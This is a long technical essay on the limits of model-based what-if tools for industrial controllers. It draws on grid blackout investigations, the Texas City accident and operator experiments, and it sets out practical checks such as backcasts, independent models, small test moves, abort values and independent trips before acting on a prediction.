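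Feedback comes too late if the plant can no longer act on it. Suppose one pump is out for maintenance and the rest can deliver at most 1,050 m³/h. The controller still gets every reading on time, and the level still reaches about 3.85 m after two hours. But the inflow is 1,100 m³/h, so even at full speed the level keeps rising by 0.1 m an hour, and the tank reaches its limit about an hour and a half later. If the operator had run the pumps at full speed from the start instead of making the cut, the level would be 3.2 m after two hours, leaving another eight hours to find a solution.

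Other moves are hard to reverse because the feedback comes too late. A reactor may have spoiled a batch before the laboratory reports the yield. The feedback can also be wrong. If the level gauge reads 0.3 m low, the controller adjusts the level until the gauge reads 3.8 m, when the water is actually at 4.1 m.

For the reactor, readings may never correct the mistake. At 94 °C the straight line predicts a yield of 92.25%, but the measured yield is 89.8%. A common kind of correction subtracts the 2.45-point difference from every prediction. The prediction for the present temperature then matches the measurement, but the correction lowers the prediction for 98 °C equally, so the predicted gain from going there is still 2.0 points. When the reactor reaches 98 °C and the yield falls, the controller subtracts a further 3.6 points and keeps the temperature high. An operator who watches only the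 corrected prediction sees it agree with the instruments at both temperatures.

### Why the alternative is more exposed to error

A simulator learned from plant records has little data on the unusual moves that operators ask about, and a good match with past records may not reveal this gap. For their what-if examples, Simethy and colleagues picked two periods in which the simulator had reproduced the recorded plan well. This was reasonable because a comparison that starts from an obviously bad prediction is useless. But it checked the simulator on the oxygen targets that the plant had used, not on the different targets in the what-if examples.

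Errors in predictions about the operator's move also last longer. If the controller's move turns out worse than predicted, the instruments show it, and an engineer may investigate. If the tool wrongly rejects the operator's move, nobody makes it, so no readings can reveal the error. Suppose the tank model contains an outdated figure that overstates the cost of fast pumping. The controller avoids fast pumping and the tool advises operators against it, so even after a year the records contain no evidence that it is cheap.

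The model's estimate for the controller's move has errors too, and they tend to make the move look better than it is, because the optimiser picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose ten plans would each save €30, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be €10 too high or €10 too low, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but all ten will be too low only one time in 1,024, so the optimiser almost always picks a plan that appears to save €40.

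The operator has chosen a different plan because of a phone call from the upstream unit. This plan would also save €30, and because the operator didn't choose it for a high estimate, the tool's estimate for it is €30 on average. The tool therefore shows the controller's plan ahead by almost €10 on average, even though the two are equally good. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Random errors and a search that selects high estimates are enough to cause it, even if the model is unbiased.

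The effect is weaker in a real controller than in this example. Pumping at 800, 801 and 802 m³/h gives three plans with almost the same error, so the optimiser has fewer independent errors than plans to choose from. An operator who tries ten alternatives and keeps the best one is also more likely to pick a plan whose error makes it look better than it is.

The effect is stronger when the error is systematic. The reactor model overstates the benefit of heat at every temperature above 87 °C, and the error grows with the temperature. The optimiser therefore chooses the highest temperature its limits allow, where the model is most wrong. Reinforcement learning can do the same over a long training run.

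### What a shared model can still catch

Many bad moves are unrelated to errors in the plant model. Suppose the operator means to enter 1,000 m³/h but types 100. The model predicts that the tank will reach its limit in 33 minutes, but because the inflow meter is faulty, the real time is 30 minutes. The error that ruined the two-hour prediction shifts this one by only three minutes, so the tool still catches the typing mistake.

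A what-if tool can also help find a forgotten limit, such as one that somebody tightened while an instrument was faulty. The operator enters the original limit, runs the query and sees that the controller would restore the production rate. The controller's own model is the right one to use here because the query tests what the controller would do.

A wrong goal shows up in a similar way. If the designers set the controller to minimise the electricity bill for only the next two hours, a six-hour run on the same model shows the later cost of pumping out the stored water. The equation for the level is correct, but the designers gave the optimiser a goal that covers too short a period.

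Testing in the shared simulator can catch more mistakes when the controller is learned, because a trained policy may do worse than the operator's alternative even in the simulator it trained in. The search for better moves in the simulated moon landing showed this. Such a result is enough reason to doubt the policy without a second model.

It is therefore reasonable to start with the shared model. A predicted overflow is always a reason to stop and check, but a predicted success deserves less trust because it depends on untested parts of the model. The reactor example shows that a predicted loss can also be wrong, so an experienced operator who disagrees with the tool shouldn't defer to it too quickly.

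### What blackout investigations found

Public accounts of a plant controller's what-if tool misleading an operator are hard to find. Investigators have documented electricity grids much better, and grid operators depend on a very similar calculation. They run their grid so that it stays reliable even after the loss of a major line or generator. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* calls this rule the "N-1 criterion". Software checks it by removing one piece of equipment at a time from a model of the present grid and calculating what would follow. This is a what-if query about a fault instead of a move. Such tools typically run automatically every 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry.

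The clearest example of a wrong model comes from Brazil, where a 500 kV line tripped on 15 August 2023, other lines nearby followed, and about 30 million people lost power. TCU (2026), Brazil's federal audit court, cites the finding that wind and solar plants supported the voltage far less than their models had predicted. The plants' owners had supplied those models, and the grid operator, ONS, used them in its studies. According to EPRI, the models left ONS unaware that it was running the grid with certain risks.

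This is the same problem as the tank's weak pump, but in a national grid. The plants did less than the model assumed, so a calculation could approve a state of the grid that would not survive the loss of one line. Running the calculation again would have given the same approval. ONS has some stake in this account, since it places the root cause at the plants. According to the Brazilian outlet Mercado&Consumo, ONS's draft report also called for validation of the mathematical models of all generators. That recommendation is an admission that the models in use were not good enough.

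The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 appears similar, but there is much less evidence about the tools. Voltage in Spain rose too high, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. This raised the voltage further until all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, states that its daily calculations always assumed that every generator would meet its legal obligations. It found that generators required to control voltage did not absorb reactive power as required that day.

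If that is right, the calculation contained the same kind of error as the Brazilian models. But Red Eléctrica was defending its own conduct, and an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. According to ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), some conventional generators did diverge from the requirements, but the requirements didn't specify how quickly generators should respond. Renewable plants ran in a mode that doesn't react to voltage, and many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs.

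It found that when power flows began to oscillate that morning, operators took agreed measures that calmed them but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. A what-if run that showed only the oscillations would have led operators to approve the measures without seeing the voltage rise.

It is not known whether anyone made such a run. EPRI, working from reports published up to October 2025, found no account of which analysis tools the Spanish control room had, how they performed, or which arrangement of lines and generators the planners had studied the day before. That arrangement matters because the grid had changed since then. One generator that the plan relied on for voltage control became unavailable overnight, and nobody scheduled a replacement. During the morning, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. EPRI notes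 that when operators switch faster than the tools can keep up, they make their next move before they have seen the effect of the last. Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies with power stations in Spain, paid for the review, so its criticism of the grid operator needs the same caution as Red Eléctrica's criticism of the generators. ENTSO-E's briefing doesn't discuss the analysis tools either. The Iberian blackout is therefore evidence that an assumption failed, but not that an analysis tool showed an operator that a particular move was safe.

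The outage of 8 September 2011 in the south-western United States left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California within 11 minutes, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012), by the American energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012), a law firm's summary, lists the failures the investigators identified. Among the failures, grid companies had not updated the neighbouring networks in the models they used to study the next day, and they couldn't see enough of those networks in real time. A study with outdated information about neighbouring networks can be correct about a company's own lines and still approve a plan that depends on a neighbour's line that is out of service.

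Yet one tool gave a useful warning that day. FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) records that 44 minutes before the loss of a major line started the outage, real-time analysis at the Imperial Irrigation District, a California utility, showed that if one of two transformers failed, the other would overload. The district's model was good enough to find this danger, whatever was wrong with the models of the wider region.

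In the blackout of 14 August 2003, the main problem with the tools was that they weren't working when people needed them, rather than that operators trusted a wrong model. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). N-1 calculations start from a state estimator, a program that works out the present condition of the grid from its measurements. At MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the American Midwest, the estimator was ineffective from 12:15 to 16:04, according to EZ-pdh's training text *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*. Computers also failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its staff lost track of the state of its grid. Several high-voltage lines tripped between 15:05 and 15:41, while MISO's estimator was still ineffective, and the blackout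 began a few minutes after 16:00.

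## How to check an answer before acting on it

An operator can check a tool's answer in several ways. The quickest takes about a minute, and the slowest as long as the plant needs to respond. Starting with the quick checks makes sense because any one of them may justify rejecting a move.

### Do the meters add up?

Whatever flows into a vessel has to flow out again or stay there. An operator can compare the flow readings with the change in level in a minute or two, or at a glance if the control system displays the sum. Energy also has to balance, so the hot stream in a heat exchanger should lose roughly as much heat as the cold stream gains.

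The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes what can happen when nobody makes this comparison. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a 170-foot refinery tower fed liquid into it for three hours without taking any out. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Just after 1 p.m., it showed about 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid was at 158 feet. About 16 minutes later, explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. Any what-if tool that started from that reading would have started 150 feet too low, whichever model it used. Comparing the flows in and out would have exposed the error, but they appeared on different screens, and neither the control system nor the startup procedure called for a balance between them.

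The operator also took the silence of a second high-level alarm as confirmation, but that alarm was broken. Nobody on the crew knew that its set point was 78% of the transmitter's range. The night shift had already filled the tower to 99.9%, so the alarm should have sounded hours earlier.

A balance can miss two errors that cancel, and it doesn't predict how the plant will respond to a new move. When it doesn't close, it doesn't show which instrument is faulty. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) makes the general point that correcting a reading takes evidence from outside the suspect channel.

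Replacing all the readings with a model's estimates can do more harm than the fault. In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026), which used artificial faults, correcting only selected fuel readings cut the error in calculated carbon dioxide by about 84%. Replacing every reading made the error more than six times as large, because most of the original readings were good. A real event can also look like a fault. *HydroGEM* (2025) describes software that looks for bad data from river gauges. In one case it caught all the bad data, but 38% of the data it flagged was genuine, and its corrections left the record slightly worse. The paper attributes the difficulty to people regulating the river's flow, and recommends treating the corrections as suggestions.

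### Running the model over the last hour

A backcast runs the model over the recent past and compares the result with the instrument readings. It takes a few minutes if the tool has a button for it, and much longer if an engineer has to assemble the data.

Suppose the tank's level gauge rose from 2.8 m to 3.0 m over the past hour. Throughout that hour, the inflow meter read 1,000 m³/h and the controller commanded 1,000 m³/h from the pumps. The meter on the discharge pipe is out of service, so the model uses the commanded flow as the outflow. Starting from 2.8 m, it predicts a constant level. The tank's area is 500 m², so the 0.2 m rise means the tank holds 100 m³ more water than the model predicts.

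The inflow meter may be reading 100 m³/h too low, or the pump may be delivering only 90% of what the controller commands. Either fault would reproduce the recorded rise exactly. A drifting level gauge would too, but the operator can check for that with a second gauge or by measuring the depth by hand. The operator reruns the controller's plan with each fault and gets 4.2 m for the low meter and 4.12 m for the weak pump. Both levels are above the 4.0 m limit, so the operator can reject the cut without knowing the cause. Holding at 1,000 m³/h brings the level to 3.4 m with either fault. If the gauge was wrong, rejecting the cut has cost €16 at the prices in the earlier cost table.

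*Contingency Detection Integrated Model Predictive Control for Resilient Load Frequency Control* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in controllers that keep a power grid's frequency steady. A change in demand and an unnoticed change in the grid itself both appear as prediction error. The paper's method considers several candidate models and identifies the one that matches the grid's present condition. At the tank, the tool could likewise keep both faulty versions running until new readings fit one better than the other.

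For the tank, a backcast and a mass balance are the same calculation, because the tank model contains only a mass balance. In a reactor, a backcast also tests reaction rates, heat losses and delays, but it has to cover a period when conditions changed. If the reactor has sat at 94 °C all day, a model with a constant correction will match every reading and still be wrong about how the reactor behaves at 98 °C.

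The backcast must also run without using the readings it is meant to predict. If the tool uses moving horizon estimation, it has already fitted the model to the past hour, so a backcast over that hour would match almost automatically. The engineer should fit the model to earlier data and keep the last hour for the test.

The 2026 review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* explains that the usual statistical thresholds for deciding when a model's error is too large often assume independent readings or a process whose statistics stay constant, and that live plant data may satisfy neither condition. For example, sixty readings taken a minute apart are not independent, so they are closer to one test of the tank model than to sixty.

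Averages can hide the errors that matter. Theos and colleagues compared their reactor's power model with recorded data from startup to shutdown and found an average difference of 6.89%. Their fast neutron model matched the detailed simulation to within 4% on average, but was off by up to 70% in places, including near the control rods. An operator worried about crossing a limit needs to know the model's largest error in that direction. The choice of test periods matters too. Simethy and colleagues tested their wastewater simulator only on periods with every reading present, which were 4.4% of the candidates, so their results may not apply when an operator uses the simulator while readings are missing.

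### Good control is not a backcast

A controller's good record can't replace this test. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example in which the plant and the model follow these equations, where u is the control move:

plant: rate of change of x = 0.3x + 1.3u

model: rate of change of x = −0.6x + 0.7u

Without control, x grows in the plant but shrinks in the model. A controller that uses this model can still find the best moves for the plant if its objective includes a suitable penalty. But if an operator asks what would happen without control, starting from x = 1.5, the model predicts that x will be 0.04 after six time units, when in the plant it would be about 9.1.

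Automatic monitoring can have the same blind spot. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, monitored an MPC controller on a simulated district heating network. They collected 35 days of acceptable operation and summarised 12-hour periods with eight numbers, the averages and variances of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand. They then measured how far each new period was from the baseline:

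T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of eight numbers, μ is its average over the baseline, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, 95% of acceptable periods should score below 15.51. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't strictly follow one and call the threshold an informed heuristic.

In a test with supply water 1 °C cooler than the controller requested, the score rose above the threshold. After three days of this, the software began adjusting the controller's costs and safety margins, and performance became acceptable again. It didn't change the prediction model, so a what-if tool using that model would still have ignored the 1 °C difference. The software refitted the model only after a large shift in heat demand that the adjustments couldn't handle. This kind of monitoring helps engineers judge whether a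 controller needs attention this week, but it is too slow to judge a particular move, and a good score doesn't show that the model is accurate.

### Has the plant been there before?

Next, the operator should search the plant's records for periods that resemble the foil, which takes minutes with a good search tool. These periods should have similar values, duration and combinations of conditions, since a fast pump and a low inflow may each be common but rarely occur together.

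Deciding whether the plant's records cover a proposed move takes some judgement about which conditions matter. A tank's records may not include pumping at 1,000 m³/h while power was expensive, but electricity prices don't affect how the water behaves, so records of pumping at that rate while power was cheap still count.

According to *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025), engineers validate a model for a particular range of conditions, accuracy and purpose, and must validate it again if any of these changes. Data from normal operation can test the model only under conditions in which the plant has operated. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this restriction, in which the mismatch between the plant and certain models fitted to data can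 be made as small as one likes, but only in a region with enough data.

*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that calibration data may stop representing the plant after a sensor drifts or the process changes. A familiar move isn't necessarily safe, either. At Texas City, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, including the final one, and stayed there for over an hour in eight of them. A search of the records would therefore have found many earlier cases of overfilling the tower.

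### Changing the doubtful inputs

An operator who doubts a number can change it and run the simulation again. A simulator as fast as the one for Avedøre, which takes about a second per run, could simulate fifty versions in a minute.

The most useful result is often the size of error that would change the decision. At the tank, the cut leaves a predicted margin of 0.2 m after two hours, which is 100 m³ of water, or 50 m³/h over that time. The cut is therefore safe only if the net flow into the tank is within 50 m³/h of the model's figure, which is 5% of the inflow. An instrument technician may already know whether the meter is that accurate.

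When several inputs are in doubt, the runs should use combinations that fit the backcast. If the inflow were 100 m³/h above the meter reading and the pump were delivering only 90%, the level would have risen by 0.4 m in the past hour, but it rose by only 0.2 m. Half of each fault does fit, and with that combination the model predicts a tank level of 4.16 m under the cut. All the combinations that fit give a final level between 4.12 and 4.20 m.

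Varying a model's inputs can't reveal an effect that the model leaves out. If an engineer tries slopes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points per degree in the straight-line reactor model, it will predict a better result at higher temperatures every time.

### How separate is the second model?

A second model can catch that kind of mistake if it uses different assumptions. It may run in seconds, but it takes much longer to build and maintain, so it has to be ready before the operator needs it. For a simple vessel, a calculation on paper is enough.

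The elements the two models share matter more than how different their software looks. The table shows what three possible second models predict for the tank if pumping falls to 800 m³/h for two hours.

| Second model | If the inflow meter reads low | If the pump is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Different software, same readings and pump data | 3.8 m | 3.8 m |
| Inflow taken from the upstream unit's own meter | 4.2 m | 3.8 m |
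| Outflow taken from a portable meter on the discharge pipe | 3.8 m | 4.12 m |
| Real level | 4.2 m | 4.12 m |

The model in the first row would give the same results as the controller's model, so it would reveal neither fault. The models in the next two rows each reveal the fault in the part they measure separately. A network trained on last year's records belongs in the first row if it still takes this year's inflow from the faulty meter. Shared design data can also give two models the same error, for example when both use the manufacturer's performance curve for a pump that has since worn.

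Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often three simulators disagreed when testing lane-keeping software for cars. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same software stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When the researchers searched with a single simulator, 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators together raised this to 70%.

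These figures come from driving simulators, which differ in their graphics as well as their physics, so the percentages won't carry over to a process plant. The researchers also count a failure as valid when the other simulators reproduce it, without checking it on a road, so a false failure caused by an error that all three simulators share would count as valid.

Disagreement is easier to interpret because at least one model must be wrong. If one model predicts 3.8 m and the other 4.2 m, the operator should check the higher level against the limit instead of averaging the two. The operator should also find out which input causes the difference.

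### A small move on the plant

Unlike these checks, a small, reversible test shows how the plant responds to a new move, but it takes as long as the plant does to respond.

*Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins for desiccant-based low-dew-point air-conditioning systems* (2026) compares a model with three step changes that the researchers made on real equipment. Raising a heater's setpoint from 20 to 22 °C warmed the supply air by 2.0 °C, and the model predicted 2.19 °C. The correct response to the other two steps was no change, which is worth testing because a model may predict effects that don't exist. The researchers had to leave humidity out of the heater comparison because a separate humidity controller, which the model didn't include, reacted to the change. An operator testing the tank faces the same problem if the controller can undo the test.

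Suppose the operator takes over the pumps when the tank level is 3.0 m and cuts their flow by 100 m³/h for half an hour. The uncorrected model predicts a rise of 0.10 m. The level actually rises by 0.20 m if the cause is the low meter, and by 0.19 m if it is the weak pump. The test confirms that the model is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because few level gauges would reliably show a difference of 1 cm. Extending the cut until the difference reaches 5 cm would take two and a half hours, by which time the tank would be at or near its limit.

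Raising the pumps to 1,500 m³/h for half an hour is a better test. The level falls by 0.40 m if the meter reads low and by 0.35 m if the pump is weak. The difference is five times as large, and the level moves away from the limit. However, the test uses more electricity, and the equipment downstream must be able to handle the extra water.

Small tests are particularly good at showing when the model has the direction of a response wrong. Suppose the operator raises the reactor from 94 to 95 °C, and yield falls by 0.25 points where the model predicted a gain of 0.5. That one-degree test is enough to remove the model's reason for going to 98 °C, provided the laboratory can measure a change of 0.25 points. A small step that matches the prediction is weaker evidence, because the model may still be wrong about larger moves.

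Some moves can't be tested safely because the plant can't reverse them or the result arrives too late. Mertens and Denil assume that engineers can't experiment on a running system, except perhaps during scheduled downtime. That assumption is too strict for a pump that changes speed every day, but it is a sensible starting point for a reactor that could lose a batch.

### Committing to a move

The checks become more useful if the plant turns them into a rule beforehand. A simple one is to commit only when

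limit − predicted peak > the error that backcasts suggest over the same period

The tank's backcast missed by 0.2 m in an hour. If the cause persists, the prediction will be 0.4 m too low after two hours. (One backcast is thin evidence, so a plant should use the largest miss from many, preferably of the same length as the planned run.)

| Pumping for two hours | Predicted peak | Margin | Margin after allowing 0.4 m |
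|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m³/h | 3.8 m | 0.2 m | −0.2 m |
| 900 m³/h | 3.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 950 m³/h | 3.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m |
| 1,000 m³/h | 3.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.6 m |

The operator should also write down an abort value, the reading at which they will reverse the move without further discussion. This value has to allow for the time it takes to take over. If the operator is pumping at 950 m³/h and the upstream unit starts, adding 300 m³/h, the level would rise by up to 0.23 m during the 15-minute delay. An abort value of 3.7 m leaves about 7 cm to spare, and running the pumps at 1,500 m³/h would then lower the level with either fault.

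The 0.4 m allowance also rules out 900 m³/h, because that plan should then end at 3.8 m and the operator would expect to abort it. Pumping at 950 m³/h should end at 3.6 m. It saves €4 instead of the €16 predicted for the controller's plan, but the smaller saving is reasonable when the operator doesn't know what is wrong.

The operator should then check the level again after half an hour at 950 m³/h, when it should be about 3.15 m. If it is above 3.20 m, the operator should repeat the backcast, because a reading that high suggests another problem, even though 3.20 m is far below the abort value. Mertens and Denil describe earlier work in which Lugaresi and colleagues similarly gave a manufacturing twin separate thresholds for a warning and for failure.

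Operators should set these numbers before the move. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends that people testing a twin of a computer network choose tolerances to suit its use and decide, before collecting any data, which runs to exclude. Without a rule for exclusions, an operator could dismiss every bad prediction at the tank by pointing to some unusual event that day.

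### Keeping the predictions

Each decision should leave a record of the full query, the model version, the raw readings, the prediction, the operator's choice and the outcome. Filling it in takes about a minute if the tool completes most of it. After a few dozen moves, staff can see from the plant's own records how large the prediction errors are and whether they grow with faster pumping or longer runs. The records will contain less evidence about moves the tool advised against, since nobody made them, and a run of good predictions for routine moves shouldn't make anyone overconfident about an unusual one.

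Somebody has to read the records. *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (2025) describes how Britain's national measurement institute found a mistake in calibrations it had sent to customers. The institute had kept its raw data separate from the analysis, so staff could correct the software and rerun it on the original measurements. They also noticed that a few old data sets had errors of more than 10 parts per million. According to the paper, investigating these could have uncovered the mistake at any time. At Texas City, computer records of the earlier startups were available to managers, yet engineers and supervisors told the CSB they were unaware of the deviations.

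### When there is no time to ask

The time available for checking is roughly

(limit − level) / rate of rise − time for the response to take effect

If the tank level is 3.9 m and rising by 1.0 m an hour, it will reach the limit in six minutes. The pumps take five minutes to speed up, which leaves one minute. The operator should increase the pump speed at once and run the what-if query afterwards.

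Engineers can prepare for this by using the tool in advance to look for a response that works under every plausible fault and to check its effects downstream. They can then put that response in the written procedure. Chemical Processing's *Don't Underestimate Overfilling's Risks* gives the example of a knockout drum, a vessel that keeps liquid out of a compressor. A high liquid level in the drum needs an immediate response, because it is too late once the compressor vibrates.

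Some protections have to work whatever the operator does or the tool predicts. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, and a trip shuts equipment down when a reading passes a limit. For the tank, a separate level switch could close the inlet valve at 3.95 m. The switch should have its own sensor and wiring, take no input from the plant model, and keep working if the tool or the network fails. The what-if tool should include the trip in its simulations so that operators can avoid setting it off, but the tool should not be able to disable the trip. A favourable prediction is never a reason to bypass a trip or raise its setting, because the trip protects the plant when the prediction is wrong.

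These devices can fail too, as the silent alarm at Texas City did, so staff need to test them and know their set points. In *BP Husky Oregon Chemical Release and Fire*, a report on a later accident at another refinery, the CSB calls for industry guidance on vessel overflow that covers instruments, safeguards and operator training, and that includes what investigators learned at Texas City.

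## What experiments show about whether the tools help

Even when a what-if tool calculates correctly, it helps only if the operator thinks of an alternative worth trying, reads the result properly and then chooses better than they would have without the tool. Testing this requires an experiment in which people face the same problems with and without the tool. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on TalkToAgent. Existing experiments cover business planning, forecasts on process displays and explanations of software decisions, and few of the participants were plant operators.

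### Planners who overrated the tool

The most direct tests of what-if queries come from business research. In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991) gave people a simulated production-scheduling task. The what-if tool improved performance for about half of them and worsened it for the rest, yet all but one said it had helped. Those who had done worse with the tool still believed this after seeing their results.

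Later experiments found a similar gap between how people performed with the tool and how they rated it. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996) describes work published in 1994 that also used a simulated production-scheduling task. The tool did not significantly affect the quality of people's decisions, but they rated it significantly more effective than working without it.

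Davis and colleagues also offered participants advice from a simple but powerful decision rule. Participants perceived no significant difference in effectiveness between the rule and what-if analysis. The researchers warn that someone who overrates what-if analysis could use it instead of a method that may well work better.

For a plant, the obvious counterpart to the decision rule is the controller's optimiser. If the model and the costs are right, an optimiser will find a better pumping schedule than a person trying one rate after another. A what-if query is more likely to help when the operator has information that the optimiser lacks, such as that the unit upstream of the tank will start early. The planning experiments compared the tool with unaided judgement and with a rule, but they didn't test that situation.

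People may have thought the tool had helped because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975 as an "illusion of control". When success depends partly on chance but the task has features that normally go with skill, people overestimate their chances of success. One of those features is active involvement, and planners are actively involved when they type in one scenario after another. In the experiments, people also took significantly longer with the tool than without it.

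Davis and colleagues proposed a second explanation. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, and someone who has looked at many predicted outcomes, a few of them good, finds it easier to imagine success. To separate the two explanations, they designed an experiment in which all participants would receive the same ten scenarios. Half would type them into the model and half would only read them, and only some in each half would see the predicted results. All of them would then say how confident they were.

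The answer would affect how to design a tool for the tank. Suppose an operator tries ten pumping rates, sees three good curves and feels surer of the chosen rate than the evidence warrants. If the effort of entering the rates caused the overconfidence, a tool that ran the usual comparisons automatically might reduce it. If seeing the good curves caused it, automatic runs wouldn't help, and the tool should also show how the chosen rate fails, for instance when the inflow rises to 1,300 m³/h.

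People may also assume a computer will help before they have used it. That assumption would produce the same high ratings even if using the tool created no illusion. The proposed experiment would partly test this, because a prior belief should raise confidence equally in all four groups.

People can do badly even with a correct model, because they try the wrong alternatives or stop too soon.

These results may not apply directly to plants, because the task was a simulated production schedule, not a process that the participants had run for years. The benefit of a tool may also depend on how far ahead it lets people plan. In one experiment in his thesis, Goillau had 15 students schedule jobs on a board representing 40 hours of machine time. Some could plan all 40 hours at once, and others only 20 or 10. Those who could plan all 40 kept the machines significantly busier. Students who worked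 10 hours at a time tended to use up the short jobs and leave the long ones, which were then hard to fit in. A what-if tool with too short a horizon makes the same mistake more likely, so results for one tool may not hold for another with a longer horizon.

A planner can also think for as long as the experimenter allows, whereas an operator has to decide while the tank keeps filling. On the other hand, an operator often sees within the hour whether a prediction was right. That ought to correct overconfidence, though the 1991 result makes this less certain, since the participants kept their beliefs despite poor results.

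The planning experiments therefore show that users' approval is poor evidence that a tool works, but they don't show that what-if tools fail in plants. Davis and colleagues cite earlier reviews that were mixed too, in which studies of computer decision aids often found no effect and sometimes found harm.

### Forecasts on the process display

Experiments on predictive displays are closer to a control room, but they test something simpler, because the operator doesn't enter an alternative move to test. In some versions, the predicted line changes as soon as the operator moves a control. This resembles a what-if query, but the operator has already made the move on the plant.

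Goillau ran three such experiments, the first on a simulated chemical reactor. Sixteen students and research workers had five minutes to make as much product as possible, which meant keeping the tank full and the temperature near 50°. Each person worked without a forecast and with each of two forecasts that showed the temperature a minute ahead. One came from running the simulation at high speed. The other was a crude extrapolation of a curve through the last three readings.

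Participants made significantly less product with the crude forecast than with none. The forecast magnified every small fluctuation in the readings, and the predicted line swung so much that participants found it confusing. Practice doesn't explain the result, because everyone used the crude forecast second or third, when they should already have been better at the task.

Participants did not perform significantly better with the other forecast than with no forecast, even though it used exactly the same equations as the "plant". Several said the task was too easy to need it, at least when nothing disturbed the incoming flow. Still, eleven of the sixteen rated control easiest with this forecast. The planners showed a similar but stronger pattern.

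In the next experiment, 15 undergraduates tried to keep two drifting pointers between 45 and 55 on their scales, though they could see only one pointer at a time. Both the simulation's forecast and a smoother extrapolation reduced the time the pointers spent outside the limits. When the pointers responded slowly, the simple extrapolation was almost as good as the full simulation, but people using it had to work the controls harder.

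A longer forecast wasn't always better. Random disturbances changed about every ten seconds, and neither forecast could anticipate them. With fast-moving pointers and small disturbances, people did best when the simulation's forecast reached about 23 seconds ahead. With the largest disturbances, the best length was about 10 seconds. All but one of the students reported steering by the far end of the predicted line, where it was least reliable. Most never noticed that the disturbances were larger in some trials than in others.

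A what-if screen could easily cause the same trouble. An operator viewing a six-hour run for the tank will probably look at the end of the curve, the part that depends most on the assumed inflow. Drawing the curve as a widening band, or ending it where past predictions have stopped being useful, might help, but nobody in this experiment tried either.

The last experiment used experienced operators and real equipment. Warren Spring Laboratory in Britain had a 90-gallon reactor with working pumps, valves and steam heating, in which water stood in for the chemicals. A computer simulated the reaction and heated the vessel accordingly. Operators added the reactant, kept the temperature within 5 °C of 60 °C, and neutralised the acid that the simulated reaction produced. The laboratory scored each batch by its calculated profit.

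Goillau gave operators a chart recorder with extra pens that marked the values predicted for 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead. The predictions came from extending a straight line through smoothed recent readings. Four operators had predictions for temperature and four for acidity (pH). Each operator also ran batches without predictions, and half of each group used the predictions first.

| Variable predicted | Average profit per batch without prediction | With prediction | Statistically significant? |
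|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | £80 | £138 | Yes |
| pH | £70 | £78 | No |

The gain from temperature prediction was large, and Goillau's analysis implies that it was similar for all four operators, at about £51 to £65 more per batch. The pH result was weaker, probably because pH moved too fast for a straight line to follow, and two of the four operators made less profit with the pH prediction than without it.

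The experiment had only four operators, and some of the averages come from only two batches. The operators also inevitably knew which recorder they had. Goillau considered whether they were simply trying harder to please the experimenter, but thought this couldn't explain such a consistent improvement. The experiment still needs repeating with more operators.

The operators' opinions were almost the reverse of the planners'. They said the temperature forecast was nice to see but not of much practical use, because temperature varied too little to need one. Several had asked for the pH forecast, which helped much less, and one of them gave up on it when the 30-second pen drifted. Goillau suggests they may have used the temperature forecast without being aware of it. Opinion was again a bad guide to performance, but this time people underrated the display. Participants' first intuitions about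 how well a different trend display, for monitoring, would work were also wrong.

Other researchers have tested displays that cover more of a plant. In an experiment on a simulated power station, people had to detect and deal with faults, some local and some affecting the whole system. Displays of past trends shortened their response times with or without predictions, so some of the benefit came from the history alone, which a plant can show without a model that might be wrong. In another experiment, early warnings of chemical-plant alarms helped people reach a diagnosis sooner but didn't make it more accurate. Predictions have also moved from pen recorders to the schematic diagrams that operators now use, the subject of *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015).

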